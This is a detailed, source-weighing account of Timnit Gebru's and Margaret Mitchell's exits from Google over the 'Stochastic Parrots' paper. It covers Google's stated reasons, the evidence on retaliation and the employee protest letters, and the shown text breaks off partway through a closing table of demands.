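# Timnit Gebru's and Margaret Mitchell's exits from Google as a precedent for AI researchers who raise risks

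## The paper and the two exits

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are computer scientists who co-led a Google research group on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Gebru's employment ended on 2 December 2020 and Mitchell's on 19 February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, which she disputes, so "exit" is the safer word for her departure. Google says it dismissed Mitchell for breaking security rules. Both women say the company punished them for speaking up. People who write about AI companies now cite the case as a precedent, meaning a guide to what will happen in similar cases.

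### The team, its leaders and the review of papers

Mitchell founded the Ethical AI team in Google's research division in late 2017. By 2020 it had about a dozen members, including social scientists and engineers. The journalist Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the team mainly did research but also tried to change products, and that Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself because nobody had assigned engineers to the work. One member got Gmail's suggested replies changed so that they no longer defaulted to "he" for an engineer. The team also devised Model Cards, short documents describing where an algorithm works well and where it fails, which Google's cloud division adopted. Google's other teams working on what it called responsible AI had closer ties to its business priorities.

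Mitchell came to Google in 2016 from Microsoft, where she had worked on software that describes images for blind people. She had noticed there that one system called a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, reached the United States as a refugee and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT showed that commercial software for guessing gender from photographs was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She joined Google that September, after Mitchell offered to share leadership of the team. The two women soon complained about the treatment of women in Google's research groups, both in meetings with Jeff Dean, the head of research, and in a 2019 document they circulated with two colleagues.

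Google researchers must get internal approval, called publication review, before they submit a paper to a journal or conference. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described the system in December 2020 from internal webpages and interviews with staff. The standard review looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Three employees said that in June 2020 Google added another round for "sensitive topics", which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before they worked on subjects such as face analysis, categorizations of race or gender, or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases that year, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the extra round.

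### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They started from how fast the models were growing. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2019, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion by early 2021. They thought nobody had given enough attention to the burdens of this growth or to who bore them.

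Bender and her colleagues took their figures on energy and money from earlier estimates by Emma Strubell's team. Strubell's team estimated that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with roughly 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also estimated that raising a standard quality score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 cost about $150,000 in extra computing. Bender and her colleagues questioned whether this was fair, since the people whom climate change hits first are seldom the people the models serve. They asked whether residents of the Maldives should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when no one was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

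Their second concern was training text that no one had examined. They traced how a very large scrape of the internet, though it might look representative of humanity, leaves out more people at each step. The developers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the text could narrow it further. One widely used collection dropped every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them to do with sex, and so probably lost much writing by gay and transgender people about their own lives. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the position of a developer whose data are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than the budget would cover.

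"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its third argument, that a language model learns only the form of language, never its meaning. According to the paper, a model strings together word sequences based on how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers supply the missing meaning because people habitually look for an intention behind fluent text. This can lead to harm through cheap extremist propaganda, stereotypes passed on to new readers, and translations that people trust because they read smoothly. The paper's example of a translation error was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Other researchers have since contested the claim that language models don't learn meaning, citing later models' results on reasoning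 tests and experiments that found internal representations of the world in some networks.

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors also warned that large language models were drawing research effort away from methods that need less data and could serve more languages. Roughly a quarter of the papers they sampled from leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much work went into beating tests of understanding with systems that, in their view, understood nothing. They asked researchers to weigh the costs before building, imagine in advance how a project might fail, and look for ways forward other than larger models, but they did not call for a ban.

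The paper surveyed existing work and included no new experiments. The draft that Bender gave MIT Technology Review had 128 references, according to the magazine's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. Mitchell expected readers to find it boring, according to Simonite, and one academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

Seven people wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Gebru approached Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in September 2020. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from their team. MIT Technology Review counted six authors that December, but the acknowledgments in the published version put the number at seven and state that an employer required some of them to remove their names. Four names remain, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell",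 a thinly disguised Mitchell, whose institution is listed as "The Aether".

### From approval to the order to withdraw

Gebru was open about the paper within Google. When Dean wrote her annual review in October 2020, she told him about the draft in her reply. He answered that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal review council, who asked for a copy.

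According to Vice, the paper went to publication review on 7 October and was approved the next day. Dean later criticised the short interval because Google asked for two weeks. Gebru and her co-authors then submitted the paper to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, scheduled for the following March. Gebru also sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment.

At about 2 p.m. on Thursday 19 November, six weeks after the approval, a video meeting appeared on Gebru's calendar for 4:30 that day. Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research and the boss of Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalled that Kacholia explained only that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable.

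Nearly everything known about that meeting comes from Gebru, but her account has stayed fairly consistent. What she wrote to colleagues twelve days later matches what she told MIT Technology Review in an interview on 14 December, except for small details such as how long before her holiday the meeting took place.

Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. According to Simonite, Gebru's notes from the time record no specific edits. The unnamed critics complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they maintained that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She sent it to Kacholia the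 next day, asked what changes would satisfy the critics, and said she hoped for further conversation rather than orders.

Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November, asking for confirmation that Gebru had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it. That day Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on rules to protect AI ethics researchers, "similar to whistleblower protection". Whistleblower protection laws forbid retaliation for telling certain recipients about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Retaliation means that an employer harms a worker because the worker raised a concern, so a claim of retaliation requires a concern, a harm and a causal link between the two.

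### Two emails and one answer

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails, to different readers and for different purposes.

In the first email, sent to Kacholia, Gebru offered, by Simonite's account, to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. If not, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team could cope. Gebru said much the same in the interview behind the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, saying that without more discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period. Dean told staff that she had demanded the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and he left out her offer to remove her name. But he too wrote that, if Google refused, she would leave and "work on an end date". The accounts therefore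 agree on the point that matters most for what followed, which is that she made her departure conditional and left its date open.

The second email went to an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies. NDTV reported its subject line as "Silencing Marginalized Voices in Every Way Possible", and Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru was replying to colleagues who were writing a document about how few women the organization had hired that year, about 14% of new staff. She wrote that Bengio had reached 39% despite having no incentive to do so. She told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She argued that diversity targets, mentoring schemes and discussions achieved nothing because leaders faced "zero accountability", and that people who spoke up for underrepresented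 colleagues only made their own lives worse.

As an example, she then described what had happened with the paper, without naming it: the sudden meeting, the order to retract, and the confidential document that she could hear read aloud but not read herself. She ended by urging colleagues to focus on holding leaders accountable and to think about pressure "from the outside", such as that from the Congressional Black Caucus, which she credited with making technology companies publish their diversity figures. In this email she set no conditions and did not mention resigning.

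Kacholia replied the next day, Wednesday 2 December, while Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on a road trip. Gebru first learned of the reply from one of her own staff, who messaged to ask whether she had resigned; Kacholia had already told the team that she had. Gebru then found the email in her personal inbox and posted its text, which Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduced. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to "#1 and #2" of Gebru's conditions. "We respect your decision to leave Google as a result ..." She wrote that the resignation would take effect that day, sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of an email Gebru had sent "last night" to staff who were not managers were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

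Kacholia used the offer as grounds for treating Gebru as having resigned, and the message to the mailing list as grounds for making the resignation immediate. Later accounts probably conflate the two emails because Kacholia combined them in one answer. Gebru tweeted that Dean had fired her "for my email to Brain women and Allies", and Platformer's headline gives the same account. In another tweet she wrote "I hadn't resigned", explaining that she had asked for conditions and had said she would respond after her holiday. By then Google had shut off her work account.

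Within days, Google staff and outside supporters said in a public letter that Gebru's exit was retaliation and that the complaint about the mailing list was a pretext.

### Mitchell's lockout and dismissal

Mitchell stayed on as head of the team and criticised the company openly. She told Dave and Dastin in December that if Google barred researchers from publishing for reasons inconsistent with good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". In January, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was due to meet leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that a company that kept alienating Black women could either undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like you".

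Mitchell was also collecting evidence. People inside Google told Simonite that she had written a script to pull notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. A source quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* said she had searched corporate correspondence for material to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. In a statement printed by Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, Google said that its systems had detected an account that "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts", and had locked Mitchell out automatically. The three descriptions differ on what material was involved, only Google's says that files were sent outside the company, and the first two come from unnamed people.

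Capacity Media dates the start of Google's investigation to 19 January 2021. That night, Gebru announced that Google had locked Mitchell out. Google had apparently told Mitchell she would lose access for "at least a few days". The lockout lasted a month, though both Gebru and Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) gave its length as five weeks.

On Friday 19 February Mitchell tweeted "I'm fired". A minute earlier she had written that the firing of Gebru had set off "a domino effect of trauma" for her and the team, and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". According to a tweet by Gebru reprinted in The Next Web (2021), Mitchell got the news through her personal email. Google confirmed the dismissal to Fortune (2021) and cited violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents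 and other employees' private data. The same day, Google told staff it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit but did not release the findings. One secondary account dates Mitchell's dismissal to 5 March, but her tweet and the company's statement show that it happened on 19 February.

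## Google's reasons and the charge of retaliation

Google has given four reasons for Gebru's exit and the handling of her paper: she resigned, the paper came too late for review, it ignored relevant research, and her email to the women's list was inappropriate for a manager. Jeff Dean gave the first three in an email to Google's researchers on 3 December 2020, the morning after Gebru's exit. Google gave one main reason for Mitchell's exit, that she took confidential files out of the company.

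Whether each of Google's reasons is true is a separate question from whether Google acted because of it. A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that is not the real one. Even a true reason can be a pretext, for instance when a company dismisses one employee for a fault it overlooks in everyone else.

### Whether Gebru resigned

Dean wrote that Google accepted Gebru's "decision to resign". The best evidence for this is her own acknowledgment that she offered to leave if Google refused her conditions. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Gebru and Mitchell both said Gebru had never offered to resign, which is hard to reconcile with what Gebru told the Los Angeles Times.

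The timing weakens Google's claim that Gebru resigned. She had offered to leave later, once her team could cope, but Google ended her employment the same day it answered her. Kacholia justified the earlier date by citing the email to the women's list, which was unrelated to the offer. Vice reported that Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation. It also reported that California law treats workers as fired if they give notice for a later date and the employer removes them at once. The article cites no statute or case, and even if Vice is right about the law, the rule may not apply to Gebru because she had not named a date.

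It seems fairest to say that Gebru made a conditional offer to resign and Google turned it into an immediate termination. Even if she did resign, that would not explain why Google cut her notice short.

### The two-week rule

According to Dean, the authors shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks' notice. He was right about the one day, as reviewers received the paper on 7 October and approved it on 8 October.

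Gebru's team replied in a letter that Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee protest group, published on 7 December. The team cited two figures from Google's own approval records. Authors submitted close to half of papers for review with a day's notice or less, and 41% of approvals came after the deadline. The same paper can fall into both groups, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

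These numbers are good evidence that Google did not enforce the two-week rule. They are weaker evidence of how it treated late papers on commercially sensitive subjects, because they are not broken down by subject and do not include how many late papers Google later ordered withdrawn.

Dean concedes in his own email that the paper "was approved for submission", which is a bigger difficulty for Google. According to VentureBeat, the team wrote in its letter that Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered the formal system. September is difficult to reconcile with the October dates, and Gebru only approached Bender in September, so the letter may be referring to an informal reading of an early draft. Whichever date is right, Google had approved the paper well before Kacholia ordered its withdrawal at a meeting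 on 19 November. In Gebru's account of that meeting and of the document Bengio read to her, the objections were to the paper's content, so lateness looks like a reason that Google added afterwards.

### The missing research

Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. For example, he said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing "much greater efficiencies", and raised concerns about bias without considering recent research on reducing it.

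The energy objection had some merit. The paper had repeated the Strubell team's estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a training procedure with an automated design search. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021 by David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, put the figure for that search at about 3.2 tonnes, some 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested full-size models, but Google had used a much smaller stand-in task. They had also assumed ordinary hardware in an average data centre, and Google's was more efficient. The correction matters to the argument because 3.2 tonnes is less than an average person emits in a year.

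But it came four months after Gebru's exit, so nobody could have cited it in October 2020. Dean's December email did not mention the error. Google had the facts needed to correct the estimate. Several of the paper's authors worked there, and a reviewer who knew those facts could have told the authors in a sentence or two.

Dean did not name the research on bias he had in mind. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had sought comments from people who had built large language models, people who studied how to reduce the models' bias, people who used them, and people likely to disagree with the paper. She had a document full of their comments and planned to work through it before publication. Sending the draft to these researchers suggests that she was not trying to hide opposing research, though the submitted version could still have left relevant work out.

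Most outside researchers thought the objection was too minor to justify the response. Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft, called it "a very solid and well-researched piece of work" in a comment reprinted in Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020). According to Simonite, Dean's complaint about the energy citations concerned one of the paper's eight sections, and he repeated it so often that some colleagues joked his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three". The conference's reviewers then accepted the paper.

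Dean's complaint was about the paper's scholarship, which the conference's reviewers were well placed to judge. Google could answer that a company may hold work carrying its name to a stricter standard than a conference does, which would be a reasonable defence if the complaint had been about reputation. Authors usually fix missing citations by adding them. The team's letter said that the final version was not due for more than a month and that Google gave the authors no written feedback and no chance to revise.

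Google told Simonite that managers had been guarded about their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. That fear might explain why Bengio had to read the criticisms aloud, but not why Google refused to let her fix the paper.

### The email to the women's list

In a message quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020), Kacholia attributed Gebru's immediate removal to "certain aspects" of the email but did not say which. Dean came closer to specifying them the next day, when he wrote that hundreds of staff had received an email from Gebru telling them to stop work on diversity programmes, and asked them to carry on.

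That account is somewhat loose, but it is based on what she wrote. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity and to think about pressure from outside the company. Many employers would object to a manager doing this.

Some colleagues also found Gebru's conduct unacceptable. One Google researcher told Simonite that it was "very far outside the norm" and described an argument in the summer of 2020. A man had praised a new text generator on a mailing list for research papers, and Gebru warned in reply that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. Others continued the discussion without mentioning her reply. She called this a common and toxic pattern, and a heated dispute about racism and sexism at work followed. The researcher thought episodes like this made people avoid her or certain technical subjects. Gebru agrees that the dispute became heated but says it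 did some good.

Google's earlier treatment of Gebru is mixed evidence. In late 2018, two months into the job, she complained on the same women's list about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women, and Dean and a human resources representative called her to a meeting. She later told Dean that a less experienced man had joined at a higher level, and Google promoted her. Dean gave her work a glowing review in October 2020. The promotion and review suggest that Google wasn't set on punishing every complaint, but they also make it harder to argue that Google had long found her conduct intolerable.

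However, some at Google had doubts about making Gebru a manager. She told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had to pass on a question from higher up, asking whether she knew that managers could get fired for things and had to represent Google. She said that others who had become managers at her level told her they had not been asked this. Google could call the question fair warning, but Gebru took it as a sign that the company held her to a different standard.

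The hardest problem for Google is that the email it cited as grounds for removing Gebru was largely a complaint. She objected to the low hiring of women, to the lack of consequences for leaders responsible for it, and to a secret review of her research. Google has to argue that it objected only to her call for staff to stop their work and would have tolerated the rest of the email.

### Mitchell's files

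Google's account of what Mitchell did changed between January and February 2021. In January, it mentioned thousands of files and external accounts in a statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2021). Its February statement on her dismissal, also printed by Axios, left these out and referred instead to confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Google did not identify the documents or the employees in either statement.

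Google fired Mitchell after investigators and a review committee recommended discipline, according to *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Standard. Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director, and a company lawyer told her team about the firing at a meeting called at short notice. A person familiar with the meeting said they explained little. Alex Hanna, a Google employee who worked closely with Mitchell and Gebru, accused the company of running a "smear campaign" against them.

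The script that Simonite's sources described, which retrieved Mitchell's own notes, sounds much less serious. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) attributes a similar account to Mitchell, who said she had used software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell's lawyers said in a press release that Google had fired her after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google". That phrase suggests a possible motive for the firing but doesn't address what she copied.

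These accounts could all be true. Notes on discrimination would probably name colleagues and describe their treatment, and Google could call that private data. If Mitchell sent the notes to a personal account or to a lawyer, the security system would have recorded files leaving the company. She may also have taken much more than notes, and nobody outside the dispute can tell without a list of the files.

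Mitchell had given Google cause to be annoyed. She wrote an essay on Gebru's firing and, Kahn reports, pinned it to her Twitter account. She argued that racism and sexism seemed to have fuelled the decision, and she criticised Dean and Kacholia by name for not taking responsibility. She also offered a less personal explanation, that senior people's incentives outweigh everyone else's in a hierarchy, so bad ideas from the top are hard to stop. The essay records her views well but adds little evidence about who decided what. VentureBeat reports that she sent Google an email containing a phrase from the essay, "a really, really, really terrible decision", shortly before the investigation began.

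On 19 January, the day her account was locked, Mitchell tweeted about Sundar Pichai's meeting with leaders of historically Black colleges. The timing looks suspicious, but if an automated rule triggered the lock, as Google says, nobody chose the moment. That explanation doesn't cover her dismissal a month later, which was a decision people made.

In its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google, which usually refuses to discuss personnel matters, had publicly accused Mitchell while it was still investigating her. The union was defending a member, so it was hardly neutral, but Google's January statement supports the complaint about timing.

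Google had dismissed activists on data security grounds before. In November 2019 it fired four employees for what it called "clear and repeated violations" of its data policies, as Fortune (2019) reported. The four denied the charge and said Google had fired them for organising against its work with the US border agency and for other workplace activism. In December 2020, according to Columbia Journalism Review, federal labour regulators filed a complaint alleging that Google had illegally interfered with workplace organising, including by firing several employees. Such a complaint does not establish that Google broke the law. The resemblance to Mitchell's case is some evidence of retaliation, but not strong evidence, because activists have more reason than most employees to collect internal documents and may really break the rules when they do.

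### Google's edits to other papers

Google's scholarly objections to Gebru's paper would be less believable if the company regularly softened research that reflected badly on its products. The best evidence of this practice is the December 2020 investigation by Dave and Dastin, based on internal correspondence and interviews. Google's list of "sensitive topics" included the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion and recommendation systems.

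One paper was about recommendation systems like YouTube's. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google products. A draft warned that the technology could promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said it could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In another case, according to one source, authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at company reviewers' request.

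A third paper showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its review took more than 100 emails. The authors dropped a passage on how this might violate copyright and European privacy law, and Google published the paper. Simonite reports that Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who studied attacks on machine-learning systems, sent a long internal email saying that company lawyers had played down a paper's findings and removed references to Google's technology, and that he likened this to "Big Brother stepping in". He was very probably describing the same paper, so the two reports support each other but shouldn't be counted as separate incidents.

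Gebru told MIT Technology Review that public relations and policy staff had "watered down" her team's results before, and that she had expected the same with this paper. One employee who had experience with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. This paper was close to search because it dealt with large language models, which Google was already using there.

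The pattern makes it quite likely that Google had a commercial or reputational motive for blocking the paper, but it is weaker evidence about the exits. In the cases Dave and Dastin described, the authors made changes and the papers came out, and there is no report that any of them lost their jobs. Carlini stayed at Google for four more years after his complaint. He announced his move to the AI company Anthropic in *Career Update* (2025). According to Willison, he left partly out of frustration at the friction he met in publishing. His case suggests that a Google researcher could object strongly to censorship and keep their job. But Carlini is not known to have threatened to leave over his complaint or to have accused Google's leaders of discrimination, so the comparison with Gebru is rough.

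### Applying the test of retaliation

Two of the three elements of retaliation, the concern and the harm, are fairly easy to show in Gebru's case. She had raised concerns about the treatment of women and Black staff, the review of her paper and, in the paper itself, the technology. Google harmed her by ending her employment at once, even if she had offered to resign, because she lost the transition she had asked for.

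Gebru's email to the women's list has the strongest causal link to her removal. Google removed her the day after she sent it and cited it in writing. It is still disputed whether the email's complaint or its call to stop diversity work provoked the decision, and both may have. The paper's link to her removal is less direct. Google's order about the paper led Gebru to set conditions, which Google declined to meet, as an employer may do for ordinary reasons. She might well have left within months anyway.

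Gebru's supporters' public letter, quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, called the list email a "pretext". That makes their case harder to prove, because they must show that some other concern was the real cause. If the email was the real reason, Google's own message supplies much of the proof. The charge of pretext better fits the reasons Dean gave for blocking the paper, since Google did not generally enforce the two-week rule and the authors could have fixed the citations.

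Some people at Google suspected that a turf dispute with the company's other responsible AI teams also contributed. In September 2020, forty employees, including people from two of those teams but nobody from Gebru's, met to discuss the future of large language models. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was just about the paper and was still trying to work out what had happened.

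Mitchell, too, criticised Google openly and lost her job. It is much harder to establish that she lost it because of her criticism than in Gebru's case, because Google cited conduct that it could punish whatever her opinions were, and by Kahn's account she acknowledged running a search of emails. The essay, the tweet and the 2019 firings make retaliation plausible but do not prove it. Better evidence would be the list of files and a record of how Google had treated employees who moved similar material but had not criticised the company.

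There is no known ruling by a court or government agency on either exit.

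## The protest letters and what Google changed

Between December 2020 and March 2021, Google employees wrote four letters about the exits. News reports sometimes mix them up, although they were written for different readers and contained different requests.

### Four letters

Google Walkout for Real Change published an open petition on 3 December 2020, the day after Gebru's exit, and invited people inside and outside the company to sign. According to NPR, the petition called the exit "an act of retaliation" and "unprecedented research censorship". It made three demands, which the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants later quoted in *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, a pledge by students not to work for Google. The first was that Dean, Kacholia and others involved meet the Ethical AI team and explain how leaders came to reject the paper.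 The other two were that Google explain the decision publicly and that it commit to academic freedom, with clear rules for reviewing research. Columbia Journalism Review described the petition as a call for Gebru's reinstatement, but none of the three demands mentions it.

On 7 December the protest group published the Ethical AI team's rebuttal of Dean's email, which included the figures on review timing. The team wrote it to correct Dean's account for the public rather than to present demands. The Verge first reported in *Timnit Gebru's team at Google is going public* (2020) that more than 1,500 Google employees had signed the rebuttal, then corrected the article because they had signed the petition instead.

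On 16 December, Alex Hanna sent Sundar Pichai and other executives a letter on behalf of the team, titled "The future of Ethical AI at Google", with demands aimed at particular executives. NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020) gives the fullest account. The team had "lost confidence" in Kacholia, accused her of bypassing Bengio to fire Gebru, and wanted Kacholia removed from their reporting line. They also asked Google to apologize to Gebru, offer to bring her back at a higher level, stop calling her exit a resignation, and give its leaders racial literacy training.

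VentureBeat, which obtained a copy, reported further demands. The team wanted Bengio to remain their manager and wanted Google to clarify its review of sensitive papers by the end of March 2021. They asked for a public guarantee of research integrity that covered subjects close to Google's business, such as large language models. They also asked Google not to punish Gebru's supporters, whether through dismissals or through reorganisations, which they believed Google sometimes used to move activists into new roles and under new managers.

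"The Future Must Be Ethical", which Google Walkout published on 8 March 2021 after Mitchell's dismissal, largely gave up on persuading Google. It described the company as "not committed to making itself better" and appealed to people who could put pressure on it. As Inside Higher Ed reported, it urged conferences to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited and to decline sponsorship from companies that retaliated against researchers. It asked universities to stop taking Google's money until the company accepted research standards that outsiders could enforce. It also asked recruits to turn Google down and lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protection, a demand that later campaigns took up.

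### How many people signed

Only the petition collected signatures on a large scale. NPR reported that more than 200 Google employees and about as many outsiders had signed by the evening of 3 December. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that the total was above 1,400 by mid-morning in California the next day, including nearly 600 Google employees. The Verge's corrected figure for 7 December is more than 1,500 employees. MIT Technology Review counted over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others on 15 December. By late March 2021, nearly 2,700 employees and just over 4,300 outsiders had signed.

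Almost everyone who signed therefore did so within two weeks. Mitchell's dismissal in February added few names, perhaps because the petition was about Gebru. According to Gadgets 360 (2021), Google's parent company had 135,000 employees, so about 2% of them signed. That is a small share, but a large number of people to publicly accuse their employer of retaliation.

### Pressure from Congress, colleagues and academics

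Nine members of Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, also wrote to Pichai on 16 December. *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020) reports that the lawmakers asked about his plans to review Gebru's firing and about Google's policies for publishing research. VentureBeat reported that they also asked what Google was doing to reduce bias in large language models, which was much closer to the subject of Gebru's paper.

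At least two engineers resigned in protest. David Baker, a director who worked on user safety, left on 19 January after 16 years, writing that Gebru's exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, left in early February over Google's treatment of Gebru and of April Christina Curley, a Black recruiter who said Google had wrongly fired her. Google disputed Curley's accusation.

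Bengio's reasons for resigning on 6 April are harder to determine. In December he had written on Facebook that he was stunned by Gebru's removal, which nobody had consulted him about. But Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, reported that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. He said he was leaving for other opportunities. Unnamed people told Reuters, in a story carried by Gadgets 360, that the firings had influenced him. That seems likely, but Google had also taken the Ethical AI team away from him in February, which could have been a separate reason to leave.

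The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which had accepted the disputed paper, suspended Google's sponsorship shortly before the March letter came out. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that keeping Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". Google's researchers could still attend and present, and DeepMind, which has the same parent company, remained a sponsor. Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell was helping to run its programme, but Ekstrand said Gebru had no part in the decision.

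Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, had applied for a Google research grant in November because he thought the company was building an excellent ethics team. Google offered him $60,000 on 10 March, and he declined it in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell. A Google spokesperson said the company had awarded more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years and Stark was the first person to refuse one, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would take no more. Two academics also stayed away from an invitation-only robotics event.

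These refusals cost Google very little money and mattered more as a threat to its standing with the academics it recruits and works with. But few others followed. Stark noted that many researchers could not afford to do what he had done, and the International Conference on Machine Learning, a much larger event, remained open to Google's sponsorship.

### Google's response

Pichai wrote to all staff on 9 December, a week before the team's letter. He said he was sorry that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some people to question their place at Google, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). He did not apologize for the decision itself. He promised a review of what had happened and did not call the exit a firing or a resignation. Gebru told VentureBeat that the memo was "dehumanizing" and cast her as an angry Black woman.

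Outside lawyers conducted the inquiry. When it ended on 19 February, Google declined to say what they had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). The "results" that one later news story says Google announced that day were policy changes, not findings about anyone's conduct.

Dean set out the changes in a memo to staff. Google would involve human resources staff in "sensitive" departures, more than double its employee retention staff, and include diversity goals in the performance reviews of vice presidents and more senior executives. Axios reported that part of these executives' pay would depend on those goals. The diversity goals came closest to the accountability Gebru had called for in her email to the women's list.

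Dean also wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry, but he did not apologise to Gebru directly. One employee called the memo "a non-apology" in KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*. Gebru tweeted that Google now proposed to do some of the things it had presumably fired her for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable".

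The day before the memo, Google had put ten teams, with about 100 researchers, into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, the engineering executive who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper. Croak, who reported to Dean, was one of Google's few Black vice presidents and a pioneer of internet telephony, but Axios noted that none of her work was directly about AI ethics. News of her appointment reached the press the night before Google told staff, and members of the Ethical AI team complained that the company kept blindsiding them. The centre lasted at least until March 2022, when Google described its work in *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022).

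It is unclear how much of this the protests caused. A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that the diversity changes reflected the organisation's needs and were not a response to any particular team. That is hard to believe, because Dean announced them in the same memo as his apology, at the end of an inquiry into Gebru's exit. A similar denial would be more plausible for the new centre, since a person familiar with the matter said Google had discussed merging the teams before Gebru left.

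### Which demands Google met

The table lists the main demands in the 3 December petition and the team's 16 December letter. "Refused" includes demands that Google is not known to have answered.

| Demand | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Kacholia explain the paper's rejection to the team (petition) | Partly met | Croak moderated a meeting between them and researchers within days, but the team was still asking for transparency on 16 December |
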